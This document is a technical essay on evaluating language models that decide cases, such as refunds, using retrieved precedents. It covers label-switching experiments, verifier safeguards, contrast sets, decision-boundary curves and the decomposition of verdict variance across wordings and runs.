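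Another test used clear-cut cases that fell under the same fictional policy but were not variants of any one target. The verdict effect was between 15.4 and 22.8 points, depending on the format, and the facts contrast was between −29.4 and −33.8. Neither test shows whether similarity itself causes the difference, because precedents from other requests also involve different facts and often different rules.

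### Requests that are not close calls

Yao and colleagues had selected the 65 targets because DeepSeek's verdicts on them could change easily. They also tested 72 requests from outside that selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. These had no close variants, so the precedents again came from another request. The verdict effect on these requests was 4.0 points (0.3 to 7.8), compared with 11.5 (2.2 to 20.9) for the selected targets in the same test. The smaller effect narrowly missed the criterion the researchers had set in advance.

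They then grouped all 137 requests by DeepSeek's decisions without precedents in that test. On the 44 that it always denied, switching the verdicts changed almost nothing (−0.3 points). The effect was 9.8 points on the 51 that it always approved, though the interval just includes zero, and 13.1 points on the 42 where its decisions varied. Past approvals did not lead DeepSeek to approve requests that it always denied without precedents, but past denials may have led it to deny some refunds that it would otherwise have approved.

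Near-copies might influence settled requests more than these precedents did. In the public-policy experiment, Luna gave the same verdict on 45 of the targets in all six runs without precedents. On those 45, the verdict effect of the targets' own variants was still 27.2 points. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from a model's consistent verdicts on a request that precedents wouldn't change them.

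For some requests, the policy fully determines the answer. The researchers wrote 24 of these, each requiring one step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase against a 14-day limit. Each precedent used the same rule and had the same correct answer as the target. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without precedents, 93.8% with correctly labelled ones and 81.2% when all the labels were wrong. The 12.5-point gap between correct and wrong labels is uncertain (−1.5 to 31.9), so the result is inconclusive on whether verdicts matter when the rules leave no discretion.

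### Earlier experiments with switched labels

Early studies that changed the labels of examples in prompts seemed to conflict. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, and accuracy barely fell. The examples still helped by showing the models what the texts looked like, which labels were possible and how to format an answer.

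A year later, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM with reversed labels instead of random ones, so that a positive film review, for example, was labelled negative. Large models could follow the reversal, while small ones ignored it and answered from what they had learned in training. Training models to follow instructions strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meaning more than their ability to learn a new one. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) likewise found that reversed labels usually made predictions significantly worse, if the model could do the task at all.

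These studies are too old to describe current models, but the difference between random and reversed labels still matters for test design. Random verdicts partly cancel out, since about half are approvals and half denials, whereas three wrong approvals all favor approval. The older studies also scored accuracy on whole collections of items, many of which a model would get right whatever labels the examples had, so accuracy could fall only slightly even if verdicts had a large effect on borderline cases. DeepSeek's results on the arithmetic requests resemble the 2022 finding, since it was about as accurate with three wrong labels as with no precedents.

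To test whether verdicts matter, an evaluator should therefore switch them all in the same direction and record how the model's decisions change. Scrambling the verdicts and recording accuracy is a much weaker test.

### Wrong verdicts in the repository

If a model follows wrong verdicts as readily as right ones, one mistaken decision can spread to later requests. Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a second model, the verifier, decides each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the stored verdict, and the new decision replaces the stored one.

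The store held 468 cases under the fictional policies. Up to half of their verdicts were reversed, either at random or among the cases that the search program ranked highest. DeepSeek then decided each of the 34 fictional targets after being shown the three stored cases that matched it best.

The table gives the results with a quarter of the verdicts reversed. The middle columns show how many percentage points DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the wrong verdicts, compared with its decisions when the store was correct. The last column gives its accuracy on 44 separate requests whose answers the rules determine, with random errors in the store.

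| Treatment of retrieved cases | Random errors | Errors in top matches | Accuracy on fixed-answer requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown as stored | +18.3 | +40.2 | 94.7 |
| Model told to re-derive each past decision | +10.8 | +39.2 | 97.0 |
| Every case re-decided by DeepSeek | −2.0 | +4.9 | 97.0 |
| Every case re-decided by Claude Haiku | +3.9 | +9.8 | 96.2 |
| Facts shown without verdicts | +2.9 | +16.7 | 96.2 |
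| No precedents | +7.8 | +18.6 | 89.4 |

Re-deciding the cases removed most of the movement, whereas telling the model to check past decisions barely helped when the errors were in the best-matching cases. Taking a majority over four runs did not help either, because all four prompts contained the same wrong verdicts. A method that ignores stored verdicts can still have a nonzero score, as the last row shows. Removing three denials makes approval more likely, and so does reversing them.

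The researchers had not planned this analysis. Their planned score also counted the verifier's own mistakes, and on that score the safeguard removed 31% to 50% of the movement, short of their 70% goal. A verifier can also change decisions when the store is correct. In that case, DeepSeek's decisions differed from those it made with the original verdicts 21.6% to 30.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the researchers reran the same prompt. This excess was clear for only one of the four versions of the safeguard.

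The safeguard suits verdicts that follow from the written policy, as most in this store do. Where the policy leaves room for discretion, a past verdict may record a judgement that the rules don't determine. A verifier would replace that judgement with a model's opinion, so people would have to review those cases instead.

### Judges given different precedents

Experiments with human judges offer a comparison, although they change the whole precedent, not just its verdict. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) independently varied the precedent and the defendant's character. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, a general, had supplied another army that committed atrocities, and he admitted knowing about them. The legal question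 was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it.

The experiment's *Online Appendix* reproduces the briefs. Half the cases cited a precedent that rejected the requirement after a long discussion, which supported the conviction. The others cited one that mentioned the requirement in passing, which gave weaker support to an acquittal. The defendants also differed in ways that had no bearing on their legal guilt. The defendant was either a Serbian general who went on to lead a political party or a Croatian general who later worked for reconciliation and whose lawyers expressed his deep regret.

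Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character, so researchers who relied on those reasons would have reached the opposite conclusion about both factors.

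A larger study, *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020; published the next year as *Judges in the Lab*), tested 299 judges from seven countries and added a stronger precedent for the defence. This precedent was a disguised version of the tribunal's actual ruling on the same facts. Judges who read it upheld the conviction only six percentage points less often than those whose precedent supported conviction. The weaker defence precedent made a difference of five points, and the defendant's character made a difference of nine. None of the three differences was significant at the 5% level.

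That is weak evidence of an effect, but it doesn't prove that precedent has none. The interval for comparing the two strongest precedents includes odds ratios of up to 4.0. If 75% of judges upheld the conviction with the defence precedent, a ratio of 4.0 would mean that about 92% upheld it with the opposing one. Spamann and colleagues instead emphasise that their data make it unlikely that precedent matters much more than sympathy. They also accept that courts reliably follow some precedents, such as the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, when everyone agrees on what the ruling requires and a higher court would reverse any departure from it.

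Sympathy is not always the stronger influence, either. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

### The same appeal decided by a model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal and varied the same two factors, the precedent and the defendant's character. The model responded strongly to the precedent and not to the defendant's character, the opposite of what the federal judges did. Its responses were closer to those of law students. *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) compared 91 students at elite US law schools with 31 federal judges and found that the students' decisions depended on the law and the judges' on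 sympathy.

Changing the instructions didn't make GPT-4o behave like the judges. Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they edited. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran do not count this in the model's favour. In a passage quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. Posner has since described a second comparison, about which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of his April 2026 lecture, AI models applied the rules consistently and without error,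 while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes. He suggests that models learn the "official story" of law from written opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek responded to different kinds of precedent. The tribunal's rulings state what the law requires, so a model can apply them to the appeal as it would a principle, without comparing the facts of the two cases or considering who won the earlier one. The refund precedents contained only facts and a one-word decision, so DeepSeek had to infer any rule behind them. The briefs in the appeal also changed along with the precedent, because each side had to argue for or against a different ruling. To find out how much of GPT-4o's response came from the earlier case itself, an evaluator could replace the cited ruling in the prompt with a plain statement of its rule and keep the arguments in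 the briefs unchanged. If the model decided the appeal the same way, the earlier case would have had no effect beyond that of its rule.

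## What do small changes to a case show?

Yao and colleagues changed the precedents and kept the requests the same. An evaluator can also keep the repository fixed and change one fact in a new request. If the model has learned from past cases what matters at a refund desk, its verdict should change when an important fact changes and stay the same when only a trivial one does.

### Three tests and a joint score

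Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a game they bought ten days ago and have played for five hours, and the correct verdict is denial. The evaluator keeps this request out of the repository and writes three close variants of it.

| Test | Change to the request | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change | The customer mentions that it rained all weekend | its verdict stays the same |
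| Decisive change | Five hours of play become four, which deserves approval | it approves the variant |
| Strengthening change | Five hours of play become seven | it does not go from denial to approval |

Each test's score is the share of pairs that pass, where a pair is an original request and one variant. The strengthening test applies the logic of forced outcomes to the model's own verdicts, so it works without an agreed right answer. The decisive-change test needs a reference verdict for the variant. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores criminal cases in a similar way, but its formula for decisive changes counts any change of verdict as a success. A model that approved the refund at five hours and denied it at four would pass, even though both verdicts are wrong.

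The joint score prevents this by counting a decisive pair only if both verdicts are right. It also reveals models that ignore the facts. The next table shows the expected scores, in per cent, when every original request should be denied.

| Model | Irrelevant | Decisive | Strengthening | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always denies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Decides by coin toss | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
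| Always right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model that denies everything never changes its verdict, so it passes every test where the change is irrelevant and fails every test where the change should alter the verdict. A repository full of denials could therefore raise a model's score for irrelevant changes just by making it deny more.

Some real models come close to giving one verdict every time. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that differ in one decisive condition, so that the facts support the charge in only one of the two. They also removed evidence from 70 other cases. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B upheld the charge 85% of the time when the remaining facts did not support it, and rejected the charge only 3.6% of the time when they did.

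The researchers then compared ways to correct this bias. The results below are percentages of the test pairs in which Qwen had originally upheld the charge both times.

| Method | Unsupported charge now rejected | Supported charge still upheld | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "lawyer" model challenges each step towards guilt | 89.1 | 61.6 | 53.8 |
| The researchers edit the model's weights (PROSE) | 85.3 | 90.8 | 76.3 |

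The lawyer model corrected slightly more wrong verdicts but made many more right ones wrong, and only the last two columns show this. Wang and colleagues also compared their edit with a simple shift in Qwen's operating point that corrected the same number of unsupported charges. The shift reversed 17.5% of the correct decisions to uphold a charge, while the edit reversed 8.5%. An evaluator could make the same comparison for a repository to check whether its cases do more than make the model more likely to deny.

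### Where the verdict changes

A single pair tests the boundary at only one point. To find where a model's verdict changes, the evaluator can vary one fact over a range. Suppose seven versions of the refund request differ only in playing time, from one hour to seven. The people who run the desk agree to approve refunds up to four hours and deny them from five, so the correct boundary lies between four and five hours. The evaluator runs each version 20 times without precedents and 20 times with each of four repositories. These approval rates, in per cent, are invented.

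| Hours played | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precedents | 95 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Repository A | 100 | 100 | 95 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Repository B | 95 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repository C | 100 | 95 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Repository D | 95 | 85 | 65 | 35 | 20 | 60 | 15 |

Each row can be plotted as a curve of approval against hours. The boundary is where the curve crosses 50%. Its sharpness is the number of hours over which approval falls from 75% to 25%, so a smaller number means a sharper boundary. The next table gives both, estimated by drawing straight lines between the points. It also gives the share of correct verdicts over all seven versions and the joint score for the versions with four and five hours.

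| | Boundary (hours) | Fall from 75% to 25% (hours) | Correct verdicts (%) | Joint score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precedents | 3.5 | 2.8 | 76 | 30 |
| Repository A | 4.5 | 0.8 | 93 | 64 |
| Repository B | 2.5 | 0.8 | 71 | 5 |
| Repository C | 3.5 | 0.8 | 84 | 19 |
| Repository D | 3.5, 5.8 and 6.2 | – | 69 | 28 |

Repository A moves the boundary to the right place. It might contain an approval at four hours and a denial at five.

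Repository B makes the boundary just as sharp but moves it in the wrong direction, perhaps because a strict employee once denied a refund at three hours. Correct precedents could also move it in the wrong direction. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, giving DeepSeek the facts of approvable past cases made it approve less often.

Repository C sharpens the boundary without moving it. It might contain an approval at one hour and a denial at seven, which confirm that playing time matters but don't show where the limit is. The model's verdicts become more consistent, which raises the share of correct verdicts from 76% to 84%. But the joint score falls from 30% to 19%, because the model also wrongly denies the four-hour request more consistently.

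With repository D, approval rises from 20% at five hours of play to 60% at six. The model may be copying a past approval for someone who played for six hours, even though a customer with five hours has a stronger claim. Small reversals can be due to chance, since a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 runs.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) measured such curves for nine models in three simulated jobs, without giving the models precedents. In one job, a support agent could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rose over five levels from a negligible fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. The rates for Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed with the price. GPT-5.4's rate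 was lowest at the fourth level and rose at the fifth.

To score reversals, Libert and colleagues divide the net change by the total movement:

M = |p_last − p_first| / Σ |p_(j+1) − p_j|,

where p_j is the rate at level j. They also correct for sampling noise. Without that correction, repository D scores 80/160 = 0.5. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9, so reversals were uncommon. But M is also 1 for a flat curve and for one that moves steadily in the wrong direction, because the researchers did not want to assume a correct answer. An evaluator who knows that approval should fall as hours rise can instead add up all the increases, which gives 40 points for repository D and zero for the others.

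### Contrast sets

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in one sound and mean different things. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general test for language models. They worried that models scored well on ordinary test sets by using shortcuts, such as words that happened to occur mostly with one answer. Researchers who knew the material edited items from ten existing tests by hand, usually to change the right answer. For example, they turned a negative film review into a positive one while keeping most of its wording.

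The edited items around one original form a contrast set. The main score, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. It extends the joint score to more than two cases. BERT, an early language model, got 93.8% of the original film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones right, but it got both versions right in only 77.8% of cases. People did about equally well on the original and edited reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edits had not simply made the reviews harder. In a harder task, judging whether a sentence correctly described two photographs, another model scored 76.4% on original items, 61.1% on edited ones and 30.1% on whole sets.

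Those models are long out of date, but the advice on design still applies. Gardner and colleagues warn against checking each edit on a model while writing it, because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They add that a contrast set can show that a boundary is misplaced but can't prove that it is correct, since nobody can write every variant.

### Experiments on moral, legal and policy cases

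Trivial changes to moral dilemmas seem to have little effect on language models' verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole. They removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a detail such as the weather, and 7.5% of the verdicts changed. They regard this as noise because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of the unedited dilemmas.

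However, the two figures are not quite comparable. The researchers counted an unedited dilemma as inconsistent if any of its three runs differed, but they ran each edited version only once and compared the result with the majority verdict on the original. By a rough calculation, a single new run on the unedited text would have differed from that majority 3% to 6% of the time, so the edits may have had a slight effect. For GPT-4.1, the reported figures suggest an effect even without this adjustment, with 7.3% for the edited versions and 3.9% for noise.

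*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) compared the effects of relevant and irrelevant changes to complaints sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints in three ways: it added a documented bank error, made the problem the customer's own mistake, or multiplied every dollar amount by ten. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and the decision model Jev then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment. They responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to such changes in the facts than to differences in writing style. This is good evidence that the facts mattered more than the style, but Priest measured only how far the decisions moved and did not test whether they were correct.

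A ratio can also be large even when the response is weak. In *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), a model trained on court records responded more to the number of earlier cases than to any other feature, but changing that number moved its predicted probabilities by only 0.0032 on average.

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing what cases add. They gave GPT-5.2 short criminal cases from a set of 8,000 and asked which statutes applied, with or without solved examples in the prompt. After decisive changes, the examples raised the score for correct statutes from 0.691 to 0.736. The score that counts any change in the answer fell slightly, from 0.743 to 0.736, so the examples seem to have made GPT-5.2's answers more accurate without making them change more often. Chen and colleagues also inserted misleading text that should have made no difference, such as references to statutes that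 did not apply. GPT-5.2 kept the same answer in only 5.7% of these cases without examples and 7.4% with them. The examples demonstrated the task, so they are only a rough substitute for precedents from a repository.

High scores on paired cases can be misleading. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on both versions of thousands of pairs, it scored 98.9% on new pairs. But its accuracy was about 50% on the cases with evidence removed, because it upheld almost every charge. It may have learned to recognise how the altered cases were written, since a language model had helped to write them. A repository could produce similarly misleading scores if GPT-4 wrote both its cases and the test variants, as could happen under Feng and colleagues' method.

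None of these experiments tests a case and its variants both with and without a repository of precedents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* varies whether precedents are present, but it uses the close variants only as precedents, not as cases for the model to decide. An evaluator could instead have the model decide the variants, which already have reference verdicts, and draw the precedents from other requests under the same policy. Without such a test, we don't know whether a repository usually moves a model's boundary to the right place.

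### Who decides that a change is irrelevant?

All three tests require a judgement about which facts matter, and that varies by field. Chen and colleagues treat a defendant's unrelated earlier behaviour as irrelevant to a criminal charge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that the narrator of a moral dilemma may deserve more blame if they admit to having reacted the same way before.

Explicit rules settle the easier questions about which changes matter. If a refund depends only on days and hours, the weather is irrelevant, and a change from five hours to four is decisive if the limit lies between them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses a written list of equivalent phrases for a related test, in which the policy changes and the case stays the same. The list includes "must not" and "is prohibited from", but Claude Haiku changed a verdict from unsafe to safe when one replaced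 the other, which the paper counts as an unreasonable flip. The paper does not penalise a model for changing its verdict on a borderline case when the policy becomes more lenient, particularly if people also disagree about the case.

Where the rules leave discretion, someone has to compare the two versions. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who designed a test also write its variants, though Caputo's objection to relying on experts applies here too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 edited dilemmas. Both found the central conflict intact in every dilemma, and 94% passed all the checks, including those for unintended changes and natural wording.

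Priest used two language models as auditors, without showing them any of the decisions. They compared complaints with rewritten versions that were supposed to keep every fact. One auditor found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other in 11.7%. To count as valid, an auditor had to detect at least 80% of the edits that deliberately changed facts. Even so, the gap between the two rates suggests that one auditor is not enough.

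Past decisions in a repository can make a fact relevant. Suppose the written policy doesn't mention gifts, but the desk has usually refunded games bought as presents. A model that reads those cases might approve a request once the customer mentions a birthday. The model would then fail an irrelevant-change test based on the policy alone, even though it followed the desk's practice. So annotators should read both the repository and the policy, and classify each change as relevant or irrelevant before they see the model's verdicts. The evaluator should separately report pairs that the annotators disagree on, because a change of verdict may be reasonable for those pairs.

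## Do past cases make verdicts steadier across rewordings and repeated runs?

Two customers request refunds for the same game, with the same dates and playing time. One writes that an update removed the co-op mode, and the other writes that she can no longer play with her friends. Both should get the same verdict, and this kind of consistency is one of the main reasons courts follow precedent. Language models given only rules are often inconsistent. Few studies directly test whether past cases help, and a repository could even make verdicts depend more on wording.

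### Where the variation comes from

If an approval counts as 1 and a denial as 0, the variance of a model's verdict on a request is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is its average approval rate over many wordings and runs. The variance is 0.25 when half the verdicts are approvals and zero when they are all the same.

Two models can have the same variance for different reasons. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* describes two models that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses at random under every wording of the prompt, while the other always chooses A under half the wordings and never under the rest. Repeating a single prompt would reveal the first kind of variation but not the second. If p_w is the approval rate under wording w, then

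p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w.

The first term, which comes from repeated sampling, is 0.25 for the first model and 0 for the second. The second term, which comes from wording, is 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

A refund desk with a repository has more sources of variation, because the program can retrieve different precedents or list them in a different order, and the desk can switch models. Let p_mws be the approval rate of model m on wording w with precedents s, where s is a particular set of cases in a particular order. If the evaluator tests every combination equally often, the variance divides exactly into

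V_total = V_runs + V_model + V_wording + V_precedents + V_interactions.

V_runs is the mean of p_mws(1 − p_mws). To get V_wording, the evaluator averages the approval rate for each wording over all models and sets of precedents, then takes the variance of those averages. V_model and V_precedents are calculated the same way. If each set of precedents is tested in several orders, the evaluator can split V_precedents into the variance between the sets' averages, which is due to the choice of cases, and the average variance within a set, which is due to the order of the cases.

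Looking only at V_wording and V_precedents can hide an interaction between wording and precedents. Suppose a model approves one wording of a request 90% of the time with precedent set A and 30% with set B, but approves another wording 30% of the time with A and 90% with B. Both wordings average 60%, and so do both sets, so V_wording and V_precedents are zero. The pairing of wording and precedents still accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.24.

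Verdicts should differ between requests, so the evaluator calculates this split for each request separately and then averages the parts across requests.

### Separating wording from chance

With only a few runs per wording, approval rates differ by chance even if the wording has no effect. The evaluator has to subtract this noise. For K wordings with R runs each, and p̂_w as the observed approval rate, the estimates are

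V̂_runs = (1/K) Σ [R/(R − 1)] p̂_w(1 − p̂_w)

V̂_wording = [1/(K − 1)] Σ (p̂_w − p̄)² − V̂_runs/R.

Suppose a model decides four wordings of a request five times each and approves them five, four, four and two times. The observed approval rates have a variance of 0.063. V̂_runs is 0.175, so chance accounts for 0.175/5 = 0.035 of that variance, which leaves 0.028 for wording. This estimate of the wording effect can be negative when the real effect is close to zero. An evaluator who averages over many requests should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high.

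*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* tests this correction on models that compare two candidate answers. When there are only two verdicts, its scores are twice the variance used here. In one check, the prompts being compared were identical, so wording had no true effect. With two runs per prompt, the uncorrected score was 0.041 and the corrected one −0.005. Before correction, Qwen3.6 appeared more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019), but after correction it was less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018).

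The same correction works for precedent sets, orders and models. For designs with many factors, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates separate variances for items, wordings and their combinations. In a safety test with three models as judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the combination of wording and judge for 12.4%, and wording alone for less than 0.5%. These are shares of the variance in the average score, which stays the same if a rewording turns some approvals into denials and as many denials into approvals. Individual verdicts may therefore still change with wording, even though its share of the variance is small.

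Other studies also find large differences between models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that, on a test of therapy conversations, scores varied far more between judges than between scenarios or repeated generations. An evaluator who tests a repository with one model therefore learns little about how the repository would affect another.

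Running the same prompt more times cannot make up for testing too few wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a fixed prompt measures only sampling noise, and that even three phrasings give an imprecise estimate.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, can make verdicts steadier across runs but less steady across rewordings. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced Qwen's variation between runs from 0.354 to 0.006 but raised its variation between wordings from 0.011 to 0.054. To see why, suppose a model approves one wording 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it may always approve the first and always deny the second. The total variance stays at 0.25, but all of it now comes from wording. Precedents could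 have the same effect if they made the model more certain under each wording without making its verdicts more alike across wordings.

### Paraphrases that keep the facts

A test of rewording is fair only if every version states the same facts. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, prepared their rewordings in advance so that every model received identical text. They made four new versions of each of 370 harmful requests from publicly available safety tests: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. For the paraphrases, translation software turned the English into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again, and a program kept only results that were neither too close to the original nor too far from it. They used a language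 model only for the indirect questions, because chatbots often refuse to rewrite harmful requests.

Claude then checked whether each version kept the intent of the original. For each of the first three kinds, 92% to 94% of versions did, compared with 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had become too abstract.

Keeping the same intent is too loose a standard for a refund desk, because a paraphrase can still ask for a refund while omitting the number of hours played. It is better to list the facts in the original, have people who haven't seen it list the facts in each paraphrase, and discard any paraphrase whose list differs. Each paraphrase needs more than one reader, as with Priest's rewritten complaints.

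Some ways of rewording a case are more likely to change its facts than others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes adding typos, adding line breaks, and replacing five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. A line break rarely changes a fact, but a synonym can, for example if "suspended" becomes "closed" in a request about an account. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* avoids this problem in one set of prompts, which only rearrange the same five sentences.

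Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a request could change whether a model answered it safely, even though the average rate of unsafe answers changed little. Averaged over five models, that rate stayed between 8% and 13% for every wording. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of four rewordings. A single rewording would change fewer. Repeating the original five times at temperature 0 produced no such change in either of the two models the researchers checked, so the wording was responsible.

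### Agreement and the base rate

The simplest measure of steadiness is raw agreement, the share of requests that get the same verdict twice. It depends heavily on how common each verdict is. A model that denies a random 95% of requests on each run will give the same verdict twice on about 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). A repository can therefore raise raw agreement just by making the model deny more often.

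Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance from the two sets of verdicts. The random denier has a kappa of 0. Zhou and colleagues provide a real example, in which two models checked the same 250 answers for unsafe content and agreed on 95.2% of them. But one flagged only 21 answers and the other 19, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, and kappa was 0.67. The figures imply that both models flagged 14 answers, out of 26 that at least one of them flagged.

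Kappa becomes erratic when one verdict is very rare, because its value then depends on a few requests. An evaluator should report it with raw agreement and how often each verdict occurred.

### How steady are verdicts under rules alone?

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution, one rule at a time. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

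The researchers tested two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 conversations. The first was to tell every model how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. The second was to rewrite the rules. To test this, one model judged each conversation under 12 methods of interpretation. On five other disputed rules, the average entropy across the 12 verdicts fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10 after the rewrite.

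Some of that improvement may come from changing what the rules require. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new version forbids it to "promote or condone" them. A reply about a soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule but may not satisfy the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial shift in meaning, though He and colleagues accept that rewriting can cause one. Past cases could settle how an unclear rule applies without changing it, but a repository would be worth the effort only if it worked better than a clearer rule.

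Verdicts also depend on which other rules are in the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. In each of five rounds, the models judged 500 scenarios once with each rule alone and once with the full set. Depending on the model, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules had significantly different violation rates, and in nearly all of these cases the model was more lenient with the full set. In one scenario, a chatbot said melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57.

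Liao and colleagues also count how often a model's overall verdict on the full set conflicts with its separate verdicts on the individual rules. This inconsistency rose from roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of the rise could be due to chance, because one wrongly reported violation among the separate verdicts is enough to create a conflict. If a model wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time, 57 separate judgements would include at least one such mistake 44% of the time. This accumulation of errors can't explain the shift towards leniency, which was measured by comparing verdicts on the same rule.

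The format of a question can matter even more than its context. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. A dispute might be about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" work covers injuries on a trampoline he installed. Each dispute came in nine formats, such as "yes or no", "no or yes", a choice between two statements, and questions about whether the model agreed that the customer was or was not covered. A model gave the same verdict in all nine formats in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

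The better models were steadier than that result suggests. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 disputes. One format asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was not covered, which confuses people too. Most of the models were also small, old or lightly trained to follow instructions, so current chatbots may do much better.

Three models, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to stopped clocks, each gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked "yes or no". One of them was the smallest instruction-trained Llama model, but across the nine formats its verdicts split five to four on 129 disputes. A model that always answered "yes" or chose the first option would produce the same split, because "yes" sometimes means that the customer is not covered. Ordinary paraphrases would have made the Llama model look perfectly steady,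 so a test of steadiness should include some questions that reverse the meaning of "yes".

### Steadier but wrong

Suppose a request deserves approval, and a repository lowers a model's approval rate from 50% to 5%. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0475 and two runs now agree 90.5% of the time instead of 50%, but the error rate rises from 50% to 95%. If p is the rate of the correct verdict, the error rate is

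1 − p = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)².

The first term is the variance. The second is the squared bias, which measures how far the average verdict is from the correct one.

| | Approval rate | Variance | Squared bias | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.50 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.95 |

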